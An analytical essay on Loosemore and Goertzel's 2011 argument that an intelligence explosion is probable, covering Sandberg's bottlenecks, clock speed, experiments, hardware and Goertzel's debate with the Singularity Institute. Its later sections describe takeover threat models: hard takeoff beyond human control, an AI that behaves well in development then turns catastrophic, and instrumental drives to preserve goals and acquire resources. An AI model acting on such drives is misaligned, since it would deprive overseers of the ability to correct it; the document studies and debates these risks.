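# Loosemore and Goertzel's 2011 essay "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable"

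## 1965 to March 2011: the question the essay set out to answer

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) is an essay by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel about what would happen after someone built a machine as capable as the best human minds. Such a machine would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), one with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that if it also understood its own design, machines hundreds of times more intelligent than people would very probably follow, a process futurists call an intelligence explosion. H+ Magazine published the essay on 7 March 2011. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, reposted it on 22 March, and Springer reprinted it in 2012 in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

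Loosemore identifies himself in the essay only as an AGI researcher. Goertzel ran the AI software company Novamente and led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He also helped run the essay's publisher, the transhumanist nonprofit Humanity+, which had taken over H+ Magazine in July 2010, according to KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010). Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduced him as Humanity+'s chairman, while the mid-2011 biography on Goertzel's website lists him as vice chairman. Anders Sandberg, whose email prompted the essay, was a futurist at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

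### Good's argument

The essay opens with a passage by the statistician I. J. Good, which Loosemore and Goertzel present their case as defending. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good and attributes a related remark to Alan Turing in 1951, but the version people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines would be better designers in turn. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

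Good made that conclusion conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993) quotes this condition in *Technological Singularity*, but Loosemore and Goertzel's quotation stops just before it, as the philosopher David Chalmers's had a year earlier. Vinge also quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

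Good's "unquestionably" depends on an assumption that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence passes 100 times the starting level in 49 generations and 1,000 times in 73. But if, as in one of Chalmers's examples, a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total never rises more than about 21% above the starting level, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said. Chalmers notes that the thesis could also fail because intelligence might have an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems might not be better designers. However, the thesis only has to hold for enough steps, in some class of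 machines, to reach superintelligence.

### Sandberg's question

On 16 January 2011, the organisers of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference* in Oxford polled participants from philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported the 35 replies in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050. Many gave substantial probability to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences. None of the survey's eight questions was about how fast machine intelligence would grow after reaching the human level.

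Sandberg put that question three days later, on 19 January, in an email titled "Limiting factors of intelligence explosion speeds" to the Extropy discussion list. He had noticed at the conference how confident people were about the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems and the improved systems make further improvements. Some were confident that the process would outrun society's ability to adapt, and others that it would be much slower.

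Sandberg thought the speed of an intelligence explosion would determine how many superintelligences there would be. A fast explosion would produce one dominant superintelligence, while a slow one would give several time to emerge. He linked this to how much "friendliness" (whether a machine's goals are good for people) matters, presumably because a lone superintelligence would have no rival to hold it in check.

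He then asked the list what the key limiting factor would be and offered seven candidates: the rate of economic growth, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information (by experiment or by interacting with an environment), software complexity, the hardware an AI needs relative to what is available, bandwidth (how much data can move in a given time), and lightspeed lags (the time signals take to cross a distance). Any of these could be a bottleneck, a factor that limits how fast intelligence grows even when the others would allow faster growth. Sandberg added that there were clearly many more, and asked how anyone could find out which limited growth the most.

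Nobody had much evidence or theory to work from. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, argued that same month that the transition might be fairly rapid. She gave four reasons, starting with the high serial speeds at which software can run, and acknowledged large unknowns. Her colleague Yudkowsky later credited Sandberg, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, with pointing out in 2010 that people had written formulas for sudden speed-ups in economic or technological growth but had hardly tried to model Good's thesis itself.

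Loosemore and Goertzel thanked Sandberg for the list, but they treated its seven factors as a case against an intelligence explosion happening at all, and promised "a clear refutation" of that case. Sandberg had asked how fast an explosion would be, and his email did not argue against one. Loosemore and Goertzel compare a first machine that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so at a steady rate the slower machine would need 50 years and the faster one 20 months. They accept that governments and companies would have much less time to adapt in the second case, but they see only "a fairly minor difference" in the underlying process. Sandberg was asking about that difference in speed. Loosemore and Goertzel don't directly address whether there would be one superintelligence or many. The closest they come is to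 say that a lone inventor is unlikely to outpace larger teams, and that a team is unlikely to keep such a project secret.

### What Loosemore and Goertzel undertook to show

Loosemore and Goertzel's argument has one absolute prerequisite, an AGI smart enough to understand its own design. This takes much more than general intelligence alone. A machine that could work as a household servant might qualify as an AGI but be no use in a laboratory. There would then be no explosion, because the speed and depth of human thought would still limit the pace of research. The explosion starts when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". Loosemore and Goertzel call this machine "the first AGI", which they prefer to the more dramatic "seed AGI".

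Loosemore and Goertzel hold that an AGI would, by definition, be able to understand its own design. It would have every form of intelligence that humans have, and by the time one exists at least some humans will understand AGI design. That last assumption fits Good's expectation that designers would first need to learn more about the human brain or human thought. It fits less well with a machine whose makers cannot explain how it works, a possibility the futurist Peter Bishop raised in a commentary printed with the 2012 version.

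The essay does not try to establish whether or when anyone can build the first AGI. Loosemore and Goertzel refer readers to a survey taken at a 2009 AGI conference, in which a majority of an "admittedly biased sample" thought AGI achievable by the middle of the century. (Sandberg and Bostrom give that survey's median date for even odds of Nobel-quality work by a machine as 2045.) They say that they consider the first AGI a high-probability outcome, but they do not argue for it, and they also set aside whatever they know as AGI researchers about how to build one. Assuming the first AGI leaves them much less to prove. Chalmers begins with AI at the level of an average human, argues separately that it will exist, and then needs a further premise to get from there to something more intelligent than any human. Loosemore and Goertzel start with a machine that already competes with the best human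 researchers, so their starting assumption covers most of that step.

Loosemore and Goertzel set a target that is modest by the standards of the subject. They use 1H to mean human-level general intelligence and aim to show a rise to roughly 100H or 1,000H, at which point machines would make discoveries 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people do now. They think no analysis could yet reach sensible conclusions about million-fold increases.

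*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* sets no deadline for the explosion. Even a climb from human level (H) to 1,000H that took a century would count as "an explosion of sorts", because machines that create more powerful intelligences would be something new in the world. A thousandfold rise over a century means doubling every ten years, or growing about 7% a year. Chalmers, explaining why people expect fast change, supposes that computer speed doubles every two years. On that assumption, an intelligence explosion in this weakest sense could run at a fifth of the pace of ordinary hardware progress. The abstract of the 2012 reprint makes a stronger claim, describing the "relatively rapid creation" of ever more intelligent systems and the "rapid emergence" of dramatically superhuman ones. It states the case for a fast takeoff (a rapid passage from human-level to far superhuman AI) more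 firmly than the body of the essay warrants.

Loosemore and Goertzel also decline to define intelligence. They observe that no existing measure is both precise and extensible beyond the human range, and they think the everyday notion will do. In this everyday sense, an explosion could produce AGIs as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches. But without a definition, 1,000H has no clear meaning as a quantity. Chalmers had warned that an argument of this kind can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so anyone making it needs to say what sort of scale they have in mind. The number is clear when the whole factor of 1,000 is speed, and Loosemore and Goertzel rely heavily on that case.

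### Clock speed and depth of thought

Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish two routes to greater intelligence. One is to raise the clock speed, so that the same thinking runs faster, and the other is to increase the depth of thought by improving the mechanisms that do the thinking. Increasing depth seems harder to them and may run into fundamental limits that nobody yet understands, whereas engineers have been speeding up hardware for decades.

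Loosemore and Goertzel's main example uses speed alone. One day at 1,000H holds 1,000 days of thinking, or about 2.7 years, and they suggest that in that time an AGI could get from high-school physics to the invention of relativity. This is slightly generous, since Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905, which comes to a little over three days at a thousand times the speed. The choice of relativity matters more than this difference, because Einstein worked largely by reasoning about results that other physicists already had. Thinking a thousand times faster does not bring a discovery a thousand times sooner if the discovery depends on a new measurement. One commenter on a forum link post, also titled *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, made this objection, arguing that extra thinking time might help a machine get through the literature but would not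 give it new data. Loosemore and Goertzel similarly say that their most striking estimate, that a 1,000H machine might deliver the next thousand years of science in one year, holds only if the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.

Writers on the intelligence explosion also disagree about whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. Loosemore and Goertzel say it does, because even human-level thinking would achieve more if it happened a thousand times faster. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, so by his definition the machine that invents relativity in a day is still at 1H. Vinge had made much the same distinction in 1993 between "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind run fast, and "strong" superhumanity, and had asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. His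 example is a good warning against assuming that speed can always substitute for depth, but it is a weaker objection to Loosemore and Goertzel, because the mind they want to speed up is already as good as the best human researcher's.

Good did not think fast components would be enough. In extracts from his 1965 paper collected by organism.earth, he expects computers to have perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but thinks an ultraintelligent machine will probably also have to be "ultraparallel", performing a huge number of operations at once.

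Relying on clock speed makes the essay's conclusion much easier to reach. A machine that runs a thousand times faster can arrive at 1,000H without each generation being a better designer than the last, so it can get there even if the proportionality thesis fails. But this leaves Good's own mechanism unproved, in which better designers keep producing better designers. The same forum commenter noticed that the first AGI has to find its faster hardware with the intelligence it already has, just as human engineers do, and nobody calls their progress an explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel could reply that a machine that gains speed can use it to look for more, and Chalmers describes how that loop could run away. If computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the total time approaches four years. But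 he treats this "speed explosion" as logically independent of the intelligence explosion.

Before turning to Sandberg's list, Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge an "irreducible uncertainty", because so many factors interact that a tiny, unexpected one might set the pace of the whole process. Yet by the end they hold that the step from the first AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". It is hard to see how both can be right. Even good answers to seven candidate bottlenecks would not rule out others, and Sandberg had said in his email that many more could be suggested.

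## March 2011: the essay's answers to seven objections

Loosemore and Goertzel answer seven objections. Six come from Sandberg's seven factors, two of which, economic growth and the availability of investment, they merge into one. They add the seventh, that human-level intelligence might need quantum computing. In the 2012 Springer version, they leave out the quantum objection and promise "a clear counterargument" instead of the refutation they promised in the magazine version, but their other answers are almost unchanged.

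### Economic growth and investment

Building better machines costs money, so a weak economy or cautious investors might slow an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel answer that a working AGI would attract money in any economic climate. Japan's economy was stagnant in 2011, but they have no doubt that its government and companies would fund a powerful AGI once someone had demonstrated one. Governments would also compete to finish first, perhaps turning whole economies over to an Apollo-style effort, and an AGI would soon earn money in software, finance and defence. They conclude that the economy's growth rate and the investment climate would "quickly become irrelevant".

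Loosemore and Goertzel leave one possibility open, a "permanent winter" in which weak funding prevents anyone from building a convincing prototype, so funding stays weak. In their "clearly biased" opinion, this is too unstable to last, and they expect an eventual burst of investment like the internet's in the late 1990s. A permanent winter would stop people from building the first AGI, but it wouldn't undermine the essay's argument, which assumes the first AGI is built and concerns what happens next.

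The essay's answer is convincing on investors' willingness to pay, and investment since 2011 has supported it. The answer is weaker on economic growth, because money can't speed up research until someone has used it to build factories, power stations and chips. Beyond a certain point, more money doesn't make that construction faster.

### Slow experiments

An AGI that wants to improve itself will have to run experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel think its quickest route would be to move to faster hardware, which would require a hardware laboratory where some experiments might be slow. The key question is how much applying a lot of intelligence would speed up the research. They concede that some of it may not speed up, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month.

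Loosemore and Goertzel reply in part that an experiment may look slow only because the experimenter hasn't thought of a quicker one. Someone studying chip fabrication might now have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, while an AGI might get the same information from "clever micro-experiments". Nanoscale engineering could speed up other processes, and AGI and nanotechnology might advance each other. They know of no physical law that would limit experiments to anywhere near their present speed.

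In a March 2011 comment on the LessWrong link post, the person who objected that thinking time does not supply new data also pointed out that an AGI would have to invent micro-experiments and nanotechnology without having either. That probably means only a slow start, since people regularly build new instruments with old ones. The same commenter's claim that discovery takes "a huge amount of dumb luck" is harder to answer, because researchers often don't know what they are missing until they stumble on it. Another commenter replied that if random exploration helps, an ideal reasoner would explore at random too, but granted that useful discoveries might be too thinly scattered for any method to find them reliably enough for steady self-improvement. The essay doesn't consider this possibility.

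Loosemore and Goertzel put most weight on the argument that science is unlikely to have reached two separate limits at once. Good scientists, they say, are expensive and in short supply for advanced research projects. They find it implausible that experiments are also running as fast as nature allows. With twice as many scientists in the world, they argue, some would surely find quicker ways to experiment. They add that companies complain about the cost of research staff and never that nature is too slow. They conclude that the limits on experiment speed must lie "further up the road, out of sight".

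This is a good argument that experiments could go faster than they do now, but it doesn't show how much faster, and the essay's case requires a speedup of 100 or 1,000 times. The argument also assumes that only one limit can matter at a time. A project's length is the time spent thinking plus the time spent waiting for experiments, so a shortage of scientists and slow experiments can both delay it, even if neither is at a physical limit. The companies' complaints are also poor evidence, because a company can do something about a shortage of staff but has little reason to complain about how fast crystals grow.

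Greenblatt and Lifland later made a more careful argument of the same kind in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp is much like a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time, a fifth of its staff and no researchers better than its median. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and staff, and only world-class researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would make progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. If so, AutomatedCorp should have a similar advantage over NormalCorp, unless human researchers happen to be at the very point where extra labour stops helping. Their best guess is a factor of about 20.

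Greenblatt and Lifland also discuss an objection that applies to the 2011 version. A well-run company spends on staff and computers until an extra dollar brings the same gain from either. It may then resemble a wheat farm, which would grow far less with a hundredth of its water but not much more with a hundred times as much. On this view, it is unsurprising that labour and experiments both hold research back, because managers have balanced one against the other. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference in AI, because researchers there have already increased their computing power more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and companies effectively cannot pay more to get much faster or better people. But most experiments in AI research are computations, so this history is of little use in judging the physical experiments Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind.

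Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that the essay does not use, gives an idea of how much slow experiments could matter. If a share f of research time cannot be shortened, and the rest goes 1,000 times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/1000).

With f at 10%, research as a whole goes about 10 times faster. With f at 1% it goes 91 times faster, and with f at 0.1% about 500 times. These values of f are illustrative. A hundredfold speed-up requires f to be below about 0.9%, which means at most about ten days of unavoidable waiting in a project that now takes three years.

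The best reply on the essay's behalf is that f need not stay fixed. If the AGI found methods that cut the waiting in the first case to a tenth, the overall speed-up would rise from 10 times to about 92. Loosemore and Goertzel expect a clever experimenter to find such methods, but they don't estimate how much they could shorten the waiting.

Making a chip, their own example, takes from 12 weeks on average to more than six months, according to ECIA, an electronics industry association. For a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, 12 weeks would be like 230 years. Some of this delay is avoidable, because wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) spend most of their time in the factory waiting in front of machines, according to an article on EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site. But even if queues took up nine-tenths of the 12 weeks and the AGI eliminated them all, each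 new design would still take about eight days, or 23 years of the machine's thinking time. It could use that time to simulate its next designs, and would then need fewer test chips if the simulations were accurate.

A tenfold speedup in research would fall short of the target that Loosemore and Goertzel set at the start. But when they sum up, they describe the explosion as an increase of two or three orders of magnitude in the speed of thought. An AGI that thinks 1,000 times faster meets that description even if it makes discoveries only ten times faster.

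### Software complexity

One objection is that an AGI might understand its own program as well as its designers do and still find it too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel give this objection only four paragraphs, because they think the AGI could leave its software unchanged and develop faster hardware. They still expect an AGI to be better at improving software than people are. It could connect directly to programming tools, including formal verification systems, which check mathematically that a program does what it should. But they say their case doesn't depend on this, since "we can always fall back to arguments based on clock speed".

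In a commentary on another chapter of the Springer book, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote that the chief challenge in AI was to find the right programs, not faster computers. Loosemore and Goertzel could agree, because in their scenario someone has already found the right program.

Falling back on hardware has an advantage that Loosemore and Goertzel don't mention. An AGI can design a faster chip without understanding itself. Even an AGI built from a neural network, which Bishop thought might never understand its own intelligence, could help build faster hardware and then run on it. The route to higher intelligence that the essay relies on most therefore doesn't require self-understanding, the essay's one "absolute prerequisite".

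However, designing the hardware may be just as hard. A commenter in the LessWrong thread gave two examples. Circuit design involves the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), and memory optimisation involves graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match). Both problems are NP-complete, which roughly means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

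The commenter worried that better hardware would then bring diminishing returns in designing the next generation. Suppose that finding the best design for n components takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more components in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The commenter had come to see this as less of a barrier than before, but still didn't think it was enough to say that better hardware would deal with software complexity.

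In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern gives the reply that the essay lacks. Complexity theory mostly concerns exact answers in the worst case, but engineers can usually manage with a good answer in an ordinary case. Programs have solved travelling salesman problems exactly for up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. The theory also leaves out constant factors. Careful programming and specialised chips can make a computation several orders of magnitude faster, even if its difficulty still grows steeply with the size of the problem.

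Gwern also answers a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70% of 2). Gwern points out that Naam assumes fixed resources, whereas an AI could obtain more computers or take more time. Complexity theory therefore doesn't prove that progress in hardware would stall, though it is a reason to doubt that designers who think a thousand times faster would produce chips a thousand times better.

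Loosemore and Goertzel call hardware speed-up "mundane and reliable", but by 2011 this was only partly true. Processor clock rates had levelled off in the mid-2000s at a few billion cycles per second. After that, manufacturers gained speed mainly by adding more processors, which speeds up a program only if its work can be split among them. A brain-like AGI might run well on such hardware, since the brain also does a huge number of things at once.

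### Hardware requirements

If the first AGI needs a world-class supercomputer, few copies of it can exist at first. This matters because Loosemore and Goertzel describe copying as one of the main mechanisms of the explosion. Each generation of humans has to train its experts from scratch because nobody can copy a skilled adult. But once an AGI became a world expert in some field, its owners could copy it as often as their hardware allowed and have an "instant community of collaborating experts".

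The copies would then help produce more copies by improving AGI designs and speeding up the production of new and faster hardware. If an AGI needed only modest hardware, the explosion would start "at full speed". If it needed a supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds of suitable machines, but probably not a million in a couple of years. The number of copies would still grow as hardware costs fell, so Loosemore and Goertzel think this requirement would dampen only the early stages.

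The argument from copying is the most original part of Loosemore and Goertzel's case, and it works even if no machine ever thinks faster or better than a person. But a thousand copies of a 1H machine would get less done than a 1,000H machine, because researchers get in one another's way and some steps have to wait for others. To allow for this, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that as an AI company's staff grows from 4,000 to 200,000, its output rises in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.3, an assumption they call pretty aggressive. Fifty times as many researchers then do only about 3.2 times as much work. They don't apply the formula beyond that range, but if it held, a thousandfold gain from copying alone would take ten billion copies. They also note that AI researchers might all think alike and therefore do worse as a group than equally able people.

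Positive feedback isn't always enough for an explosion, as Chalmers's example of shrinking gains shows, but Loosemore and Goertzel also assume that it is. Each round of copies would have to improve hardware enough to allow a bigger round next time.

The expected delay is realistic. A new chip factory takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022). Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026) reported in June that customers wanted more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could supply, even as it hurried to expand. TSMC has announced another factory in response to strong demand, and production there is due to start in the first half of 2028, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. These customers have to wait even though they have plenty of money. Delays of a few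 years barely weaken an argument that sets no deadline, but they matter a great deal for Sandberg's question.

### Bandwidth, lightspeed and quantum computing

Bandwidth could limit an explosion in two ways. One is that AGIs might not be able to exchange data fast enough. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that this would matter only if AGIs sat idle waiting for a free channel, which they consider unlikely because research on intelligence has so many separate parts. This seems right for the early stages, when there would be plenty of independent work to share.

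Loosemore and Goertzel worry more about bandwidth inside a single AGI. If every item in working memory had to connect to every other, 100 items would need 4,950 connections and 1,000 items would need 499,500, about a hundred times as many. This could restrict depth of thought. They again answer with clock speed. A brain-like AGI running at the pace of neurons would exchange information only about once a millisecond, which leaves room to speed up the same design by several orders of magnitude.

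Loosemore and Goertzel answer the objection about lightspeed lags in much the same way. The brain has to work with fluid-filled pipes and slow molecular gates, and they call a thousandfold speedup from switching to silicon and copper a conservative estimate. Lightspeed lags would prevent this gain only if evolution had happened to produce a biological design about as fast as any electronic version could be, which they say would be a bizarre coincidence.

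Here the appeal to coincidence works better than it did for experiments. A research manager can shift money between staff and equipment until both limit the work equally, but silicon was never available to evolution. Arithmetic also supports Loosemore and Goertzel. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and 300 metres in a microsecond, so a machine that fits in one building could run at a thousand times the pace of neurons. Delays would be significant only between widely separated machines. A signal takes at least 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, which to an AGI thinking a thousand times faster than a person would be like a 33-second wait for a person.

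The quantum objection is that ordinary computers might not be able to produce human-level intelligence. Quantum computers can simulate some physical systems much faster than ordinary computers can, and perhaps the brain is one of those systems. Loosemore and Goertzel see no evidence for this, since nobody had observed quantum coherence (the delicate state that quantum computing depends on) in anything as large and wet as a brain. Even if the brain did use it, other methods might solve the same problems. And if intelligence really required quantum computers, the explosion would have to wait until engineers developed them. Loosemore and Goertzel also reject the idea, associated with Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, that the mind relies on "quantum gravity computing". They consider it speculation with no foundation in current science.

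This objection is mostly about whether anyone can build the first AGI, so the Springer version loses little by dropping it. But Loosemore and Goertzel overlook that their main reason for expecting higher clock speeds, the long record of progress in ordinary chips, would not apply to an AGI that could run only on quantum computers.

### How much depends on clock speed

Loosemore and Goertzel's answers on software complexity, bandwidth within an AGI and lightspeed lags all depend on making the AGI run faster. Their answer on experiments partly depends on this too, and they add that people already expect large increases in hardware speed without help from AGIs. The answers on investment, copying and quantum computing don't need higher clock speeds, although copying does need more chips.

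This makes slow experiments more important than the other objections. If faster hardware takes years to test and manufacture, then the fallback for software complexity and internal bandwidth takes years too. The AGI could avoid the wait only if the extra speed were already available. An AGI that ran at the pace of neurons, on chips that can switch a million times faster, might have that much speed to spare. But the chips might need all their speed just to reach human level, with each processor doing the work of thousands of neurons in turn. Loosemore and Goertzel say that the first AGI's hardware requirements "could very well be" modest, but they don't argue for it.

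## 2010 to 2015: the authors' dispute with the Singularity Institute over catastrophe

In the essay, Loosemore and Goertzel never ask whether people would survive an intelligence explosion, and they don't name the Singularity Institute. They expect "all sorts of dramatic implications for science, society and humanity", but say that reviewing what others have written about these is "not our purpose here". The word "friendliness" occurs once, in Sandberg's email, and they don't discuss it. They treat a race between governments to build AGI only as a reason to expect plenty of funding. Someone worried about safety would count it as a danger, because competitors in a hurry have less time for precautions.

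Loosemore and Goertzel's quotation from Good also omits his condition that the machine be docile. A blogger's copy of the essay, dated two days after H+ Magazine published it, ends the quotation at the same place, so the IEET didn't make the cut. The omission doesn't affect their argument, because Good's condition applies to his claim that people would need to invent nothing else, and he expected the explosion either way. But a reader who knew Good only through the essay would not learn that he saw control as a problem.

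Both authors wrote about catastrophe elsewhere, Goertzel before the essay and Loosemore mostly after it. Both rejected the institute's view, for different reasons.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

On 29 October 2010, less than five months before the essay, Goertzel published a blog post titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which the IEET also carried. In 2008 the institute had helped his company Novamente pay for the start of OpenCog. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed, and he was still an adviser when he wrote the post. Many comments on an earlier post about his AGI work prompted it, including one that compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

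The Scary Idea, as Goertzel words it, is that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had found no clear written argument for this, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
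3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel grants that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true. He finds the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. But he also thinks that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that makes a mind reluctant to crush others, though he is no surer of this than of the opposite.

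Goertzel doubts that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. His argument partly misses the concern, which is that a machine would act on an incomplete version of those values. People's values may survive gradual change, but that doesn't show that an incomplete copy would be good enough.

He thinks a hard takeoff seems possible, but he doesn't know how to estimate the odds with any confidence. He considers it very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expects progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He also doesn't have a strong sense of what would happen to people if a hard takeoff began from an AGI that seemed friendly but wasn't provably so. He thinks the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

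These answers mostly express uncertainty. They are enough to reject "highly likely", as Goertzel set out to do, but they leave room for a substantial risk. He accepts that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he worries much more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction, or hurriedly building a superhuman AGI that then does harm of its own accord.

Goertzel also doubts that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine would rest on current physics, which might change, and nobody knows how to define "friendliness" as a goal precisely enough for a proof. He adds that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting to eat us once we reach an IQ of 333. This last argument is weak, since a proof could be very useful without covering every conceivable disaster. His better argument is that any system that achieves high intelligence with realistic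 computing resources will probably be somewhat unpredictable. GOLEM, the one design of his own that he thought might be provably safe, would need far too much computation to build.

But unproven AGI is no less dangerous if provable safety is unachievable. Anyone who accepted the four premises would then conclude that nobody should build AGI. Goertzel's optimism therefore depends on his doubts about the premises.

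His alternative is to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics along with their thinking. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thinks giving up on AGI would also harm people, since AGI could cure diseases and protect against other technologies. The plan works only if early systems don't take off by themselves, and if their behaviour is a good guide to that of far more capable ones. Yudkowsky had already questioned the second assumption in 2008, with the example of an AI that seems to work well during development but turns catastrophic once it is smarter than its programmers.

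### From unknown odds to no serious doubt

In October 2010 Goertzel could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, but in March 2011 he and Loosemore wrote that the step from the first AGI to an intelligence explosion should not be a subject of serious doubt. This raises the question of whether he had changed his mind.

As worded, the two statements look almost contradictory. In the IEET copy of the post, Goertzel describes hard takeoffs as events in which AGIs "recursively self-improve and massively increase their intelligence". He gives no timescale, so his description, taken literally, covers almost exactly what the essay calls an intelligence explosion. However, the premise he was discussing also included the claim that people would have little hope of stopping the process, which suggests a fast one.

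If a hard takeoff has to be fast, the essay's loose time limit removes the contradiction. Someone can be sure that machines will eventually become a thousand times as intelligent as people and have no idea whether it will take 20 months or 50 years, roughly the times implied by the essay's two example doubling rates. The essay's starting point also helps, because in his post Goertzel expected no hard takeoff until an AGI had reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and the essay assumes that one already has.

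Under this reconciliation, the conclusion that Loosemore and Goertzel consider beyond "serious doubt" is too weak to support the institute's premise about hard takeoffs. If the climb took a century, people would have decades to notice a dangerous AGI and respond. The essay could support the institute's fears only if it showed that the explosion would be fast, and Loosemore and Goertzel leave that open.

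Goertzel was later much more definite about speed than he had been in 2010. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, Goertzel (2015) expected the gap between human-level AGI and a world-transforming Singularity to be "significantly less than 16 years". If the Singularity required the essay's thousandfold rise in intelligence, intelligence would have to double about every 19 months or faster. His estimate is still compatible with a takeoff that lasts several years.

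### The Singularity Institute's side

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in writing between January and May 2012. By then Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had written a chapter for the Springer collection that reprinted the essay. They argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that an intelligence explosion might well follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit them enormously.

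Goertzel found little to dispute in this. He called it "plain vanilla" and thought the claim about control was so heavily hedged that it was almost obvious. He thought neither it nor his own essay with Loosemore would excite anyone who already knew the subject. He and the institute agreed about the explosion itself, but he complained that people there said much stronger things in conversation. He recalled Salamon telling a class at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI not based on an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said a random mind was unlikely to be friendly. When he objected that nobody planned to build a random mind, she said instead that even a small risk called for great care.

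That is only Goertzel's account, but Muehlhauser conceded the main point. He said the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write such an argument for whatever view he reached after working through the question.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) supplied part of the case in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, using evidence from moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. This makes it hard to program an AI to want what we want before it outgrows our control, they argued. In the debate, Muehlhauser himself concluded that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly steer the world towards something other than what humans want, because what humans want is complicated and even we are confused about it.

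Much of the debate was about a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought this goal too stupid for a superintelligence. He suspected that a highly intelligent system could not run on explicit goals alone, and that it would drift away from goals like this one as it interacted with the world. Muehlhauser replied that a machine has a strong reason to keep its current goals, since it would be less likely to achieve them if it changed them. He drew on work by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that protecting oneself, acquiring resources and preserving one's goals are useful for achieving almost anything. Goertzel objected that Bostrom claimed this only for a "wide range" of goals, which might not include those of the AGIs people actually build.

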